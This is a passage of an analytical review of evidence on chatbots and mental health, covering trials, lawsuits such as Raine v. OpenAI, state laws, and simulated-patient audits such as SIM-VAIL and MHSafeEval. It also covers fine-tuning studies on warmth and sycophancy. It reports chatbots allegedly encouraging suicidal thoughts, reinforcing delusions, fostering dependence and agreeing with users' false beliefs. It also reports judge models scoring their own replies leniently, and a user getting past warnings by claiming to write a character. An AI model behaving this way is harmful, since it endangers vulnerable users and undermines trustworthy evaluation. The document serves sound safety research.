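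The company had expected the app to reduce symptoms more, and it had designed the trial to have a 90% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.8 points on a 21-point anxiety scale. The result is a reason not to treat time spent with a chatbot as a sign of benefit. People who chose the app's guided sessions had a greater reduction in anxiety, but they may have been more motivated to begin with. The two groups reported adverse events at similar rates, though the trial excluded anyone who said they were at risk of self-harm.

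University researchers led a smaller trial that included ChatGPT. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) assigned 147 adults to three weeks of ChatMind (a therapy chatbot), ordinary ChatGPT or no intervention. On one depression questionnaire, the two chatbot groups improved by almost the same amount, and both improved more than the group with no intervention. The differences on a second depression questionnaire and on measures of anxiety and well-being were not significant.

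ChatMind did not outperform ChatGPT on any measure. But the trial was designed to detect only a very large effect, so it could have missed a modest advantage for either one. Only 39% of the ChatMind group completed all nine sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group. The trial excluded people under psychiatric treatment and recruited partly through a well-being app with the same parent company as ChatMind.

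At least one trial has compared a chatbot with human-led treatment. According to ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026), distressed university students had lower anxiety after 12 weeks with a conversational AI platform than after face-to-face group therapy. Group therapy is a more relevant comparison for Jacobson's claim than a waiting list, but this result from students does not show how a chatbot would compare with individual therapy for severe depression.

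Reviews combine trials by converting their results to a common scale, usually Cohen's d:

d = (average in the chatbot group − average in the comparison group) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* reports an average effect on depression of −0.40 standard deviations, from ten studies with 1,301 participants. With the spread of scores in the Limbic trial, that would be about two points on a 27-point questionnaire. For anxiety, the average from eight studies was −0.03, which is practically nothing. Results varied a good deal across the depression studies, and AI-based chatbots are a broad category, so the averages may not hold for current language models.

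How long any benefit lasts is also uncertain. Suhas and colleagues cite a 2024 review that found no substantial effect on depression or anxiety three months later. They also cite a 2025 review in which only 16% of studies of language-model chatbots had tested efficacy rigorously.

### Harms too rare for a trial to find

A trial can show an average benefit and still miss a serious harm to a few people. If nobody among n participants suffers a certain harm, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. This rule comes from asking how high the rate p could be before a run of n people without the harm became unlikely, with a chance of only 5%:

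(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The limit is 2.8% for the 106 people in the Therabot group and 0.9% for the 322 people who got Limbic Care. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 1,000, a trial with 106 users would have a 90% chance of having no such case, but a service with 100 million users would harm 100,000 people.

Suicide is rarer still, at about 9 deaths per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, one would expect 0.0015 deaths among 106 people in eight weeks. Participants with depression have a higher risk, but a trial of this size is still far too small to measure a change in it. The Woebot and Limbic trials excluded people at risk of self-harm, which is a reasonable way to protect participants but leaves out the people for whom any effect on suicide risk matters most.

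### What the research on harm consists of

Trials are poor at finding rare harms, so researchers have to rely on other evidence. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, published in August 2026, found 119 articles and placed each under one topic.

| Topic | Articles | Most common kind of article | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms in general | 32 | Conceptual discussion (32) | 0 |
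| Use for mental health support | 29 | Tests of replies to written prompts (18) | 1 |
| Overreliance for thinking and study | 15 | Correlational studies (5) | 3 |
| Dependence on a chatbot | 36 | Correlational studies (19) | 1 |
| AI psychosis | 7 | Conceptual discussion (6) | 0 |

Only five of the 119 articles were experiments, and three of those were about thinking and academic work. The experiment on dependence was the four-week ChatGPT trial. About a third of the articles contained no data. Case reports were also rare, despite the attention they get, and the review counted one on mental health support.

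Tests with written prompts can show that a model sometimes gives dangerous advice, but not whether people follow or ignore it. One survey in the review suggested that regular users seldom came across harmful content. One of the few studies that followed people over time surveyed 3,843 adolescents twice. It found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression.

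The review deliberately excluded research on benefits, so its count cannot show whether chatbots do more harm than good. It did not grade the quality of the studies, and agreement between the people who selected the articles was only moderate. It also reports no randomised trials of harm, although elsewhere it describes the ChatGPT study as one.

### Raine v. OpenAI and later suits

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco County Superior Court on 26 August 2025. Their son Adam had died by suicide that April, aged 16. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and later confided suicidal thoughts to it. The complaint includes his chat logs. OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025.

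| Matter | What the parents allege | What OpenAI replied |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's replies | They encouraged suicidal thoughts, gave information about methods and discouraged Adam from telling his parents | ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times |
| Safeguards | The company weakened them before releasing GPT-4o, and its monitoring system flagged his messages but nobody acted | He got around the warnings, for example by saying he was creating a character, and broke the terms of use |
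| Cause | ChatGPT cut him off from his family and kept him from getting care | He had had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT and found information about suicide elsewhere |

Much of what both sides say about the chatbots' replies could be true. Moore and colleagues found that GPT-4o could recommend professional help and supply dangerous information in the same reply. Neither a count of referrals to crisis lines nor a selection of the worst messages shows the full mix of helpful and harmful content in a chatbot's replies. The dispute over what caused the harm is harder to settle from chat logs alone.

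The case was still open in 2026, and no court had ruled on whether ChatGPT caused his death. Other families have brought similar suits, and the California courts have grouped some of them as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. Grouping lets the court handle common issues together and is not a ruling on who is right.

Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits on 16 October 2026 and expected them to join that group. One concerns Mathias Habib, who died by suicide at 15. His family's lawyers say he had no history of mental health problems and that philosophical conversations with ChatGPT convinced him that life was suffering. The other two plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, say months of manipulation by ChatGPT led to psychosis, from which they are recovering.

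At least one suit concerns medical advice rather than suicide or delusions. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026) reports a claim by David Rosenthal, 39, who was hospitalised with mental health problems soon after he began consulting ChatGPT. He alleges that it helped him choose medications, gave him dosing instructions and reassured him when he ignored his doctor.

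In an earlier case, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in 2024 after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. A federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed in May 2025. At that stage, a judge assumes that the allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal claim. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury had decided whether the allegations were true.

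### How many deaths one would expect anyway

The World Health Organization estimates that about 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, roughly 9 for every 100,000 people in the world. Suppose that a chatbot has 1.2 billion users, that they die by suicide at this average rate, and that the chatbot has no effect on them whatever:

1,200,000,000 × 9 / 100,000 = 108,000 deaths a year

That is more than 2,000 a week. Some of these people would have talked to the chatbot about their distress, some of them on the day they died. So even a long list of such deaths would not show that the chatbot had raised the suicide rate.

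The calculation also doesn't show that the chatbot is harmless. If it increased suicides by 5%, it would cause 5,400 additional deaths a year, but nobody could detect them in the total. The starting figure of 108,000 isn't known to within 5%, because chatbot users differ from the world's population in age, country and health. A chatbot could also cause 5,400 deaths and prevent 5,400 others, which would leave the total at 108,000.

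Transcripts can narrow down what happened in a particular case. They show whether the chatbot supplied information that the person then used, argued against telling a parent, or responded to a clear statement of intent. The timing also helps, since suicidal thoughts that appear in the first conversation cannot have been caused by later ones. This evidence matters a great deal in court, where the question is whether a company's product harmed one person, but a transcript covers only one of the influences on that person's life.

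Researchers need a comparison group to learn whether a chatbot changes the suicide rate. They could compare similar people who used different models, or compare users whose model a company had changed with users whose model it had not yet changed. Detecting an increase from 9 to 9.9 deaths per 100,000, with an 80% chance of success and the usual statistical threshold, would require following about 18 million people in each group for a year. Only the largest chatbot companies have that many users, and they would need to link their records to death registers without exposing what people had written.

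Studies of milder outcomes can be much smaller. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) combined donated chat histories with a depression questionnaire for 766 people, of whom 195 scored above a common threshold for depression. Unlike the logs that Moore and colleagues collected from people who reported harm, these include many users who were well. The two groups had similar numbers of conversations, averaging 238 for people above the threshold and 246 for the others. The researchers used a language model to label the topics people wrote about, and they treat those labels as exploratory. Because the questionnaire measured only recent symptoms, it cannot show whether years of conversations had made anyone better or worse.

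### Legal duties and the FDA

US states have acted first, without waiting for this evidence, and New York and California now require crisis protocols for companion chatbots. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services, and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a person. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires a protocol to prevent content that encourages suicide and extra reminders for users known to be minors. It also lets people injured by a violation sue.

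California law defines a companion chatbot partly by its ability to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. That definition could cover a general assistant, but a company can argue that its product serves another purpose. Neither state's law limits how often a detector may miss danger or raise a false alarm.

Other states restrict AI therapy itself. Since August 2025, Illinois has prohibited AI from making independent therapeutic decisions or communicating with clients as a therapist, but licensed professionals can still use it for administrative and supporting tasks. Nevada prohibits companies from claiming that an AI system can provide mental health care. Utah allows mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI and limits what companies can do with users' data. These laws can fail to protect people who confide in a general assistant.

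The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also bases its regulation on a product's stated purpose. It treats software as a medical device if the maker intends it to diagnose or treat a condition, and generally doesn't regulate products for everyday well-being. A company that says its chatbot treats depression therefore has to give the FDA evidence, while one that offers "support" may not, even if the same people use both. When the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed generative AI for mental health in November 2025, the agency had not authorised any such device. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* notes that both this committee and Britain's medicines regulator have said these products ought to be safe. The committee can only advise the FDA, which still has to decide what evidence would be enough.

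## Tests with simulated patients and judge models

Companies change their chatbots too often for researchers to trial every version, and researchers can't ethically give a suicidal person a chatbot to find out whether it fails. Many therefore use simulated patients, which are language models instructed to play a person with a given history, symptoms and way of talking. A simulated patient can take part in hundreds of conversations without putting anyone at risk. Because it can't recover or fall ill, these tests measure what a chatbot writes, not how people fare afterwards.

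### Why single questions miss some risks

People with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) have intrusive thoughts that cause anxiety, and they perform rituals to relieve it. A man with OCD might ask a chatbot whether he left the stove on. "You checked it twice, so it's almost certainly off" is a reasonable reply. A few minutes later the doubt returns and he asks again. By the tenth time, asking the chatbot has become one of his rituals, and the relief from each answer keeps the ritual going. A test that grades each reply separately could pass all ten, because each is reasonable on its own.

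Most automated tests grade single replies to a fixed set of messages, according to *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026). They tend to look for obvious failures, such as encouraging self-harm. If the messages never change, developers can end up training models to do well on them without making the models safer in general. Human testers can adapt as a conversation develops, but they are slow and may keep returning to the same few tactics.

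### A multi-turn test, step by step

A test based on the stove conversation might work like this (the details are invented):

1. Researchers write a profile. Daniel is 34, checks the stove up to 30 times a night and types short, anxious messages. He wants to hear that the stove is off and changes the subject when anyone mentions therapy. A clinician checks that the symptoms fit together.
2. They run the dialogue. A program gives Daniel's profile to one model and passes the messages it writes to the model under test, which sees only the conversation. The two take turns for up to ten exchanges. Replies vary, so the researchers repeat the conversation several times.
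3. A judge model rates the transcript against written criteria. One criterion might run from 1, if the chatbot sympathises but helps Daniel tolerate the doubt, to 10, if it reassures him every time he asks.
4. Clinicians rate a sample of the same transcripts without seeing the judge's scores. If the two sets of ratings agree well enough, the researchers rely on the judge for the rest.

### Measuring agreement with clinicians

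Rank correlation measures whether two raters put the same conversations in the same order. Suppose a clinician and a judge model each score five conversations from 1 (safe) to 10 (clearly harmful):

| Conversation | Clinician's score | Judge's score | Clinician's rank | Judge's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 8 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 7 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| D | 9 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| E | 10 | 6 | 5 | 5 |

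With no ties, the usual formula is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of conversations and d is the difference between the two ranks. The ranks differ by 1 for B and for C, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order. But if a score of 7 or more counts as unsafe, the clinician considers four of the five conversations unsafe and the judge considers none unsafe, a disagreement that ρ does not measure.

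When raters only sort conversations into safe and unsafe, researchers can count how often they agree, but some of that agreement will be luck. Suppose a clinician and a judge each call 10 of 100 conversations unsafe, and they have five of those in common. They agree on those five and on 85 safe ones, which makes 90%. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

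If two raters each labeled 10 of 100 conversations "unsafe" at random, they would agree on "unsafe" 1% of the time and on "safe" 81% of the time, so chance agreement is 82%. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. A judge that called every conversation safe would also agree with the clinician 90% of the time, but its kappa would be 0.

### SIM-VAIL

Weilnhammer and colleagues published their test, SIM-VAIL, in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. VAIL stands for "vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop", a conversation in which replies that seem supportive keep strengthening the thoughts or habits that make the user unwell. The stove conversation would be one example.

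Three psychiatrists wrote 30 user profiles by combining five vulnerabilities with six aims. The vulnerabilities were depression, psychosis, mania, OCD and insecure attachment, which here means a strong fear of being abandoned. A simulated user might want the chatbot to:

- agree with a distorted belief
- offer reassurance that lets the user avoid something
- become a source of emotional dependence
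- agree that the symptoms are trivial
- approve or help plan a risky action
- admire an extreme state of mind

The supplement to *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* lists the instructions for the simulated users. A manic user with a risky plan, for example, is excited about a sudden career change or a large financial bet and invites the chatbot to support it. The instructions barred users from asking for methods of self-harm, violence or crime, so a chatbot could not pass just by refusing an obviously forbidden request.

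Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated all the users. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, Grok 3 and 4, and Llama 3.1 70B, all released in 2024 or 2025. Each model had three conversations with each profile, 810 in total. A conversation ended after ten exchanges, or earlier if the simulated user decided that the chatbot had failed.

Claude Opus 4.5 then scored each conversation on 13 mental health dimensions, including enabling self-harm, reinforcing false beliefs, encouraging dependence, playing down symptoms, giving unsafe medical advice and expressing stigma. The main results use the broadest dimension, "concerning behaviour", which runs from 1 (none) to 10 (clearly harmful).

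| | Most concerning replies | In between | Least concerning replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's vulnerability | Psychosis, mania | Depression, insecure attachment | OCD |
| User's aim | Admiration, dependence, risky action | Agreement with a belief, playing down symptoms | Reassurance |

Grok 4 had the worst average score of the nine models. Both Grok models did especially badly with manic users, although they were close to the other models with OCD users. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, averaging 1.02, and GPT-5 came next with 3.02. Newer models generally scored better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok.

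Some combinations of condition and aim led to worse replies than either would suggest alone. Chatbots usually handled users with OCD well, but did less well when the user wanted to depend on the chatbot or get help making rituals more efficient. When depressed users presented their suffering as a sign of depth, chatbots were more likely to enable self-harm. The researchers also simulated healthy users with the same six aims, and the chatbots' replies to them were significantly less concerning.

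The paper calls its results a "risk floor", which suggests that the real risk is at least this high. The term is misleading if "risk" means how often people receive such replies, because the researchers instructed the simulated users to draw out failures. The University of Oxford, where several of the researchers work, says the findings do not estimate how often concerning conversations happen in ordinary use.

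### Does the conversation form a loop?

Replies became more concerning as conversations went on, most quickly with manic and psychotic users. One of the journal's reviewers objected that this did not prove there was a loop, because a model might get worse in any conversation with an unwell user, whatever the user wrote.

The researchers responded with two experiments on about 500 of the conversations, both described in the journal's *Peer Review File*. In each conversation, they found the first reply that scored 7 or more. In one experiment, they replaced the user's preceding message with a calmer version and had the chatbot reply again. The new replies were clearly safer, so the chatbots were responding to what the user wrote.

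In the other experiment, the researchers replaced the chatbot's concerning reply with a safer one and let the conversation continue. On a ten-point scale, the next reply scored 0.68 points lower than in an unaltered copy of the conversation, and the fifth reply scored 0.42 points lower. These differences are modest, but they came from changing one message. A developer could apply this finding by using a classifier to catch the first bad reply and rewriting it before the user sees it.

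The evidence for the user's half of the loop, in which the model's replies affect the user, is much weaker. Simulated users pushed towards their aim only slightly less after the safer reply, and they had instructions to keep pushing. Whether a real person would calm down or become more agitated depends on the person, and can't be determined from a model following a script.

### How well doctors agreed with the judge

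In the version of the study first submitted to the journal, one psychiatrist provided the only human check on the judge. After the editors asked for more human checks, the researchers recruited 27 doctors, who rated 375 exchanges, each made up of one user message and the chatbot's reply. The doctors' scores correlated with the judge's at 0.49, while scores from two doctors who rated the same exchange correlated at 0.41. Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that the judge was at least as reliable as an independent clinical judgement.

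This comparison slightly favors the judge because individual doctors score inconsistently, which lowers the correlation between two doctors twice but the correlation between a doctor and the judge only once. If the raters' errors are independent, correcting for this gives a correlation of 0.49/√0.41, or about 0.77, between the judge and the average of a very large group of doctors. That is good agreement, but it applies only to the ordering of exchanges, because the researchers first removed differences in how harshly each doctor scored.

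The doctors also don't appear to have been specialists in this kind of judgement. Six were family doctors, three were non-specialists, one was an anaesthetist and the other 17 did not disclose a specialty. A doctor who has never treated OCD might see repeated reassurance as kind. One reviewer noted that most people who don't know how OCD works would offer it.

A more serious gap is that the doctors rated single exchanges, although SIM-VAIL exists because single exchanges can hide a problem. Only Weilnhammer, the lead author and a psychiatrist, rated whole conversations for comparison with the judge, and his ratings agreed well with the judge's (0.73, where 1 is perfect). Independent clinicians would also need to rate whole conversations before those scores could count as clinically validated.

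Microsoft AI paid for the doctors' ratings, employs the senior author, and pays Weilnhammer as a consultant. The study did not test Microsoft's assistant, Copilot.

### MHSafeEval's four roles

A chatbot can contribute to the same harm in different ways. *MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) sorts harmful exchanges by whether the chatbot or the user starts the harm and whether the chatbot takes part directly or indirectly. The examples in the table are invented and all concern a user who becomes cut off from friends.

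| Chatbot's role | Who starts it | Involvement | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perpetrator | Chatbot | Direct | It tells the user, unprompted, that they need nobody else |
| Instigator | Chatbot | Indirect | It hints that the user's friends may not really care, and the user withdraws |
| Facilitator | User | Direct | The user decides to drop their friends, and it writes the messages |
| Enabler | User | Indirect | The user announces the same decision, and it says to do whatever feels right |

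These distinctions could help developers find the right remedy, because a perpetrator has to stop volunteering something harmful, while an enabler has to start objecting. The test covers 28 kinds of failure by combining the four roles with seven kinds of harm, such as blaming the client, encouraging dependence and treating normal emotions as an illness.

GPT-4o mini plays a client based on one of 58 profiles and tries to elicit a particular failure in up to ten turns. It also judges the conversation, scoring severity from 1 to 5. If the score is below 2, the system uses the judge's comments to make the client's approach more provocative and tries again, for up to five rounds. It keeps the worst conversation for each kind of failure.

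By this measure, the test succeeded against all eight models almost every time, with rates from 91.4% for MiniMax M2.5 to 99.7% for Gemma 4. The eight also included Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Most models failed nearly every time on dependence, on treating normal emotions as illness and on gaslighting (defined here as distorting or denying the client's experience). They did somewhat better at avoiding abusive language and false statements.

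Those rates depend heavily on the low threshold and the repeated attempts. If a single attempt had a 40% chance of scoring 2 or more, at least one of five independent attempts would do so 92% of the time. The test is therefore more useful for finding examples of each failure for developers to study than for estimating how often a client would encounter one. It also provides little evidence about which model is safest, because the best and worst are so close together.

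### Slingshot's audit of real conversations

Researchers design simulated conversations to contain danger, which most real conversations don't. *Beyond Simulations*, the January 2026 study of Slingshot AI's chatbot Ash, repeated four published safety tests, including the set of 30 questions about suicide, and then audited 20,000 real conversations with Ash. Some of its authors are Slingshot employees. In the tests, Ash gave harmful replies less often than general-purpose models did, but it still failed far more often than in the audit.

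In the audit, a judge model flagged conversations that showed signs of risk, and clinicians reviewed them. They found no case of suicide risk in which Ash had failed to offer crisis resources. They did find three mentions of self-injury that had not triggered a crisis response. How serious those three misses look depends on the number one divides them by:

| Compared with | Number of conversations | Share missed |
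|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 20,000 | 0.015% |
| Conversations flagged for risk | About 790 | 0.38% |
| Conversations flagged for self-injury, if there were 200 | 200 | 1.5% |

The first figure is accurate but is a poor measure of safety, because most of the 20,000 conversations contained no risk for Ash to miss. Adding another 20,000 chats about exam stress would halve the rate without making Ash any better at noticing self-injury. The second figure, which the study also reports, is about 25 times higher. The third is hypothetical, but it shows that if some of the flagged conversations were only about suicide, the rate for self-injury alone must be higher still.

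Even 0.38% is a minimum. If the judge model overlooked a conversation, no clinician reviewed it, and any failure in it went uncounted.

Finding no suicide-risk failures also leaves room for a low failure rate. By the 3/n rule used earlier for trials, zero failures in 790 relevant conversations would make a failure rate above about 0.38% unlikely. If only 300 of the flagged conversations involved suicide, that upper limit would be 1%. At a 1% failure rate, a service with 100,000 such conversations a year could fail to offer crisis resources in 1,000 of them.

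These limits cover only the conversations that the judge flagged. Suppose 400 users showed signs of suicide risk and the judge flagged 360 of them. If Ash responded properly to those 360 but failed the other 40, its failure rate would be 10%, yet the audit would find no failures. This could easily happen if the judge and Ash's own safeguards both miss the same indirect messages, such as a user asking who would take the dog. To detect such failures, clinicians would have to read a random sample of the unflagged conversations.

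The audit also counted a case as handled if Ash offered crisis resources, but a reply can do that and still be harmful.

### Unrealistic patients

In SIM-VAIL, the doctors rated the simulated users' messages an average of 4.15 out of 5 for realism and judged only 1% of them clearly artificial. But they saw one message at a time, so their ratings don't show whether the simulated users behaved realistically over a whole conversation. Real users get bored, contradict themselves, make jokes, stop to sleep and sometimes take good advice. The simulated users kept steering towards a fixed aim, and part of the rise in concerning replies may come from that persistence.

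The patient profiles also describe typical symptoms, but people talk about distress differently depending on their age, culture, education and language. A chatbot could do well with an articulate simulated patient and miss the same illness in someone who writes in slang or in a second language.

Simulated conversations are usually short as well. SIM-VAIL's had at most ten exchanges, whereas the logs that Moore and colleagues collected from people who reported harm averaged about 82 messages per conversation, or roughly 41 exchanges. When the SIM-VAIL researchers extended the conversations that had ended early to ten exchanges, the average score rose by only 0.23 points, but this does not show what happens after forty.

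A tested model may also differ from the product people use. SIM-VAIL tested the models through developer APIs, without the memory, company instructions and extra safety filters that a consumer app may have. The app could be safer than the tested model because of its filters, or riskier because of its memory.

### Shared errors and recognised tests

If one model plays the patient, gives the replies and judges them, the same mistake can affect every stage. For example, if the model treats constant reassurance as kind, the patient it plays may sound satisfied with reassurance, and the model may then judge it favorably. In MHSafeEval, GPT-4o mini both played the client and judged the result, and Grok 4 did both in Hua's simulation.

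SIM-VAIL provides some of the best evidence that models judge their own replies leniently. Four of the tested models also judged the conversations, and on average each scored its own replies 0.9 points less concerning than the other three did. The gap was 1.76 points for Grok 4 and 1.3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 0.32 for GPT-5 and 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The main scores avoid this problem because Opus 4.5 was not one of the tested models. It may still partly affect the turn-by-turn scores, since Sonnet 4.5 produced them and was also tested. To check whether favouritism explained Sonnet's first place, the researchers had GPT-5 play the users and judge Sonnet's replies. Sonnet's average rose from 1.02 to 1.9, still well below the 3.02 that GPT-5 had received from Anthropic's models. A fair comparison would run all nine models through the GPT-5 version, but favouritism is unlikely to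 explain a lead that large.

Using a judge from another company reduces models' leniency toward their own replies, but it doesn't remove errors that all the models share. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 agreed closely on SIM-VAIL's overall risk scores, with a correlation of 0.91, but they could both be wrong about the same replies because developers train language models on much of the same text and with similar methods. Researchers can find such errors only by comparing the models' scores with people's.

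A model might also recognise that it is being tested and behave more carefully than it would with a user. SIM-VAIL checked for this and found no conversation in which a model recognised the audit. But the judge could only see the transcript, and a model can respond to the typical features of a test without mentioning them. A better check would compare the model's replies to real messages, donated with consent, with its replies to simulated messages that describe the same problem. If the replies to the simulated messages were consistently safer, the test would be overstating the model's safety.

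## Fine-tuning on examples to isolate a single trait

Tests with simulated patients can show that one chatbot agrees with delusions more than another, but not why. Finished models from different companies differ in many ways, some of them unpublished, so comparing them can't show which difference was responsible. SIM-VAIL and the exposure therapy study by Suhas and colleagues both have this limit.

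To isolate a single trait, researchers copy a model, fine-tune the copy on examples of that trait, and give both versions the same test. Because the versions started out identical, any difference beyond chance comes from the added training. Researchers need to do more work to find out which part of the training caused it.

### Model organisms and control copies

In AI research, a model organism is a language model that researchers have deliberately trained to show a harmful behaviour so that they can study its causes and remedies. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) includes one for sycophancy. In its training examples, users give correct answers and the model confirms them. The researchers then test whether the model also confirms wrong answers. If it does, it has learned a general habit of agreeing, even though agreeing was right in every training example.

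Fine-tuning can also make a model lose knowledge or write shorter answers, whatever the examples were meant to teach it, so researchers need other copies of the model for comparison. Suppose they train a copy to be warm and it gets 18% of medical questions wrong. The table gives invented results for three other copies.

| Copy | Wrong answers | Gap to the warm copy | What the gap measures |
|---|---|---|---|
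| Untouched | 10% | 8 points | All effects of the extra training |
| Same conversations, original tone | 15% | 3 points | Warm wording alone |
| Same conversations, cold tone | 9% | 9 points | Warm wording compared with cold |

In this example, the extra training causes five of the eight points of damage whatever the tone, and warmth causes the other three. Comparing the warm copy only with the untouched copy would make warmth look responsible for all eight. Adding the cold copy would seem to confirm this, because cold wording happens to offset the damage from the extra training. Only the copy trained in the original tone makes it possible to separate the two effects.

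Researchers also test general abilities such as arithmetic. If the model fine-tuned to be warm has become worse at everything, its medical mistakes may have nothing to do with pleasing the user.

### Training models to be warmer

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested whether warmer models are also less accurate (*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, *Nature*, 2026). They started with 1,617 conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT, balanced the set across several kinds of request, and included refusals so that the training would not teach models to accept harmful requests.

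For the 2025 preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, researchers had GPT-4o rewrite all 3,667 chatbot responses as if the user's closest and most supportive friend were speaking. In instructions published in the preprint, they told GPT-4o to use empathy, reassurance and informal language while keeping every fact unchanged. They compared 50 of the rewritten messages with the originals to check that the facts had stayed the same.

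The researchers fine-tuned five models on the warm responses: Llama 3.1 8B (B stands for billions of parameters), Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o. To measure warmth, they used an older language model to calculate whether each response was more likely to follow words like "My friend said" or "The stranger said". Human raters also found the new responses warmer. Warmth rose quickly during the first two passes through the training data and then levelled off, so the researchers tested the models at that point.

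The tests used questions with known answers on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The researchers reworded the medical exam questions to sound like a user asking about a relative. GPT-4o scored the responses, and people checked a sample of its scores.

All five models made more mistakes after warmth training. Their error rates, originally between 4% and 35%, rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The increase was 8.6 points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which doesn't match these averages and may describe particular models on the harder versions of the questions.

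### Sadness and false beliefs

For the harder versions, the researchers added a sentence about the user's feelings, the user's relationship with the model, or the stakes. In some versions, the user also suggested a wrong answer. In one example, a user who feels down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model's reply corrects them, while the warm model's reply expresses sympathy and agrees.

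| Added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| High or low stakes | 7.4 |
| Relationship with the model | 6.6 |
| Any emotion | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Wrong answer suggested by the user | 11.0 |
| Wrong answer and any emotion | 12.1 |

The gap in error rates between the warm and original models widened most when users expressed sadness, reaching about 11.9 percentage points. Anger and happiness did not significantly change the gap. It shrank to 5.2 points when users expressed admiration or deference towards the model, so personal messages did not always widen it.

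The 11-point figure overstates the increase in sycophancy. In the same analysis, warm models made 6.8 points more errors even when the user suggested no answer and expressed no emotion. Only about four of the 11 points therefore come from a greater tendency to follow the user's mistake. The warm models would probably have made the other errors anyway.

These tests are also quite different from a conversation about mental health. The researchers wrote five sentences for each type of context and attached them to factual questions, so a user might express sadness and then ask where a fashion designer was born. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that real users may rarely combine the two. But a question such as "Is it safe to stop my tablets?" often comes from someone who is distressed, and some answers to it are better than others.

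### What the cold copies ruled out

To check whether fine-tuning of any kind would have caused these errors, the researchers trained cold copies of Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations, but with direct, concise and emotionally neutral responses. The preprint had included cold copies of only Qwen and Llama. Error rates for the cold copies ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. The cold copies did significantly better than the warm ones in 79% of test conditions.

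According to the preprint, GPT-4o produced the cold responses by removing the warmth from the warm ones. This strengthens the comparison, because any factual error introduced in the first rewriting would probably appear in both sets.

Other checks also suggested that warmth caused the increase in errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals in arithmetic and refused harmful requests about as often. On a test of broad knowledge, only Llama 8B got worse, by 8.6 points. Warm responses were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in errors only from 7.4 points to 7.0. Instructing a model to be warm, without fine-tuning it, also tended to increase errors, although the effect was smaller and less consistent.

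The comparison is weaker for some models than for others. Training the cold copy of GPT-4o was unstable, so the researchers used a lower learning rate, which makes smaller changes at each training step. That copy may have stayed accurate partly because it changed less. They trained no cold copies of Mistral Small or Llama 8B, even though Llama 8B was the only model that lost general knowledge.

Comparing a warm copy with a cold one also can't separate the harm of warmth from any benefit of coldness. If brief, direct responses make a model more accurate, that gain could hide damage caused by the fine-tuning itself, as in the invented example above. The study had no copy trained on the conversations in their original tone.

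### A challenge from a same-data control

*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, October 2026) supplied that missing control. The researchers rebuilt the dataset from the same source with 15,870 conversations, about ten times as many as before. For each of three models with roughly 8 billion parameters, they trained one copy on the original responses and another on warm rewrites. The table shows score changes in percentage points on the four tests most similar to the earlier ones. MASK measures whether a model stays honest under pressure.

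| Test | Llama 3.1, original tone | Llama 3.1, warm | Qwen3, original tone | Qwen3, warm | DeepSeek-R1, original tone | DeepSeek-R1, warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misconceptions | −9 | −9 | −9 | −6 | −3 | −2 |
| Honesty (MASK) | −16 | −8 | +32 | +34 | −26 | −11 |
| Trivia | −2 | −6 | −5 | −9 | −14 | −5 |
| Medicine | −2 | −3 | −3 | −4 | −10 | −9 |

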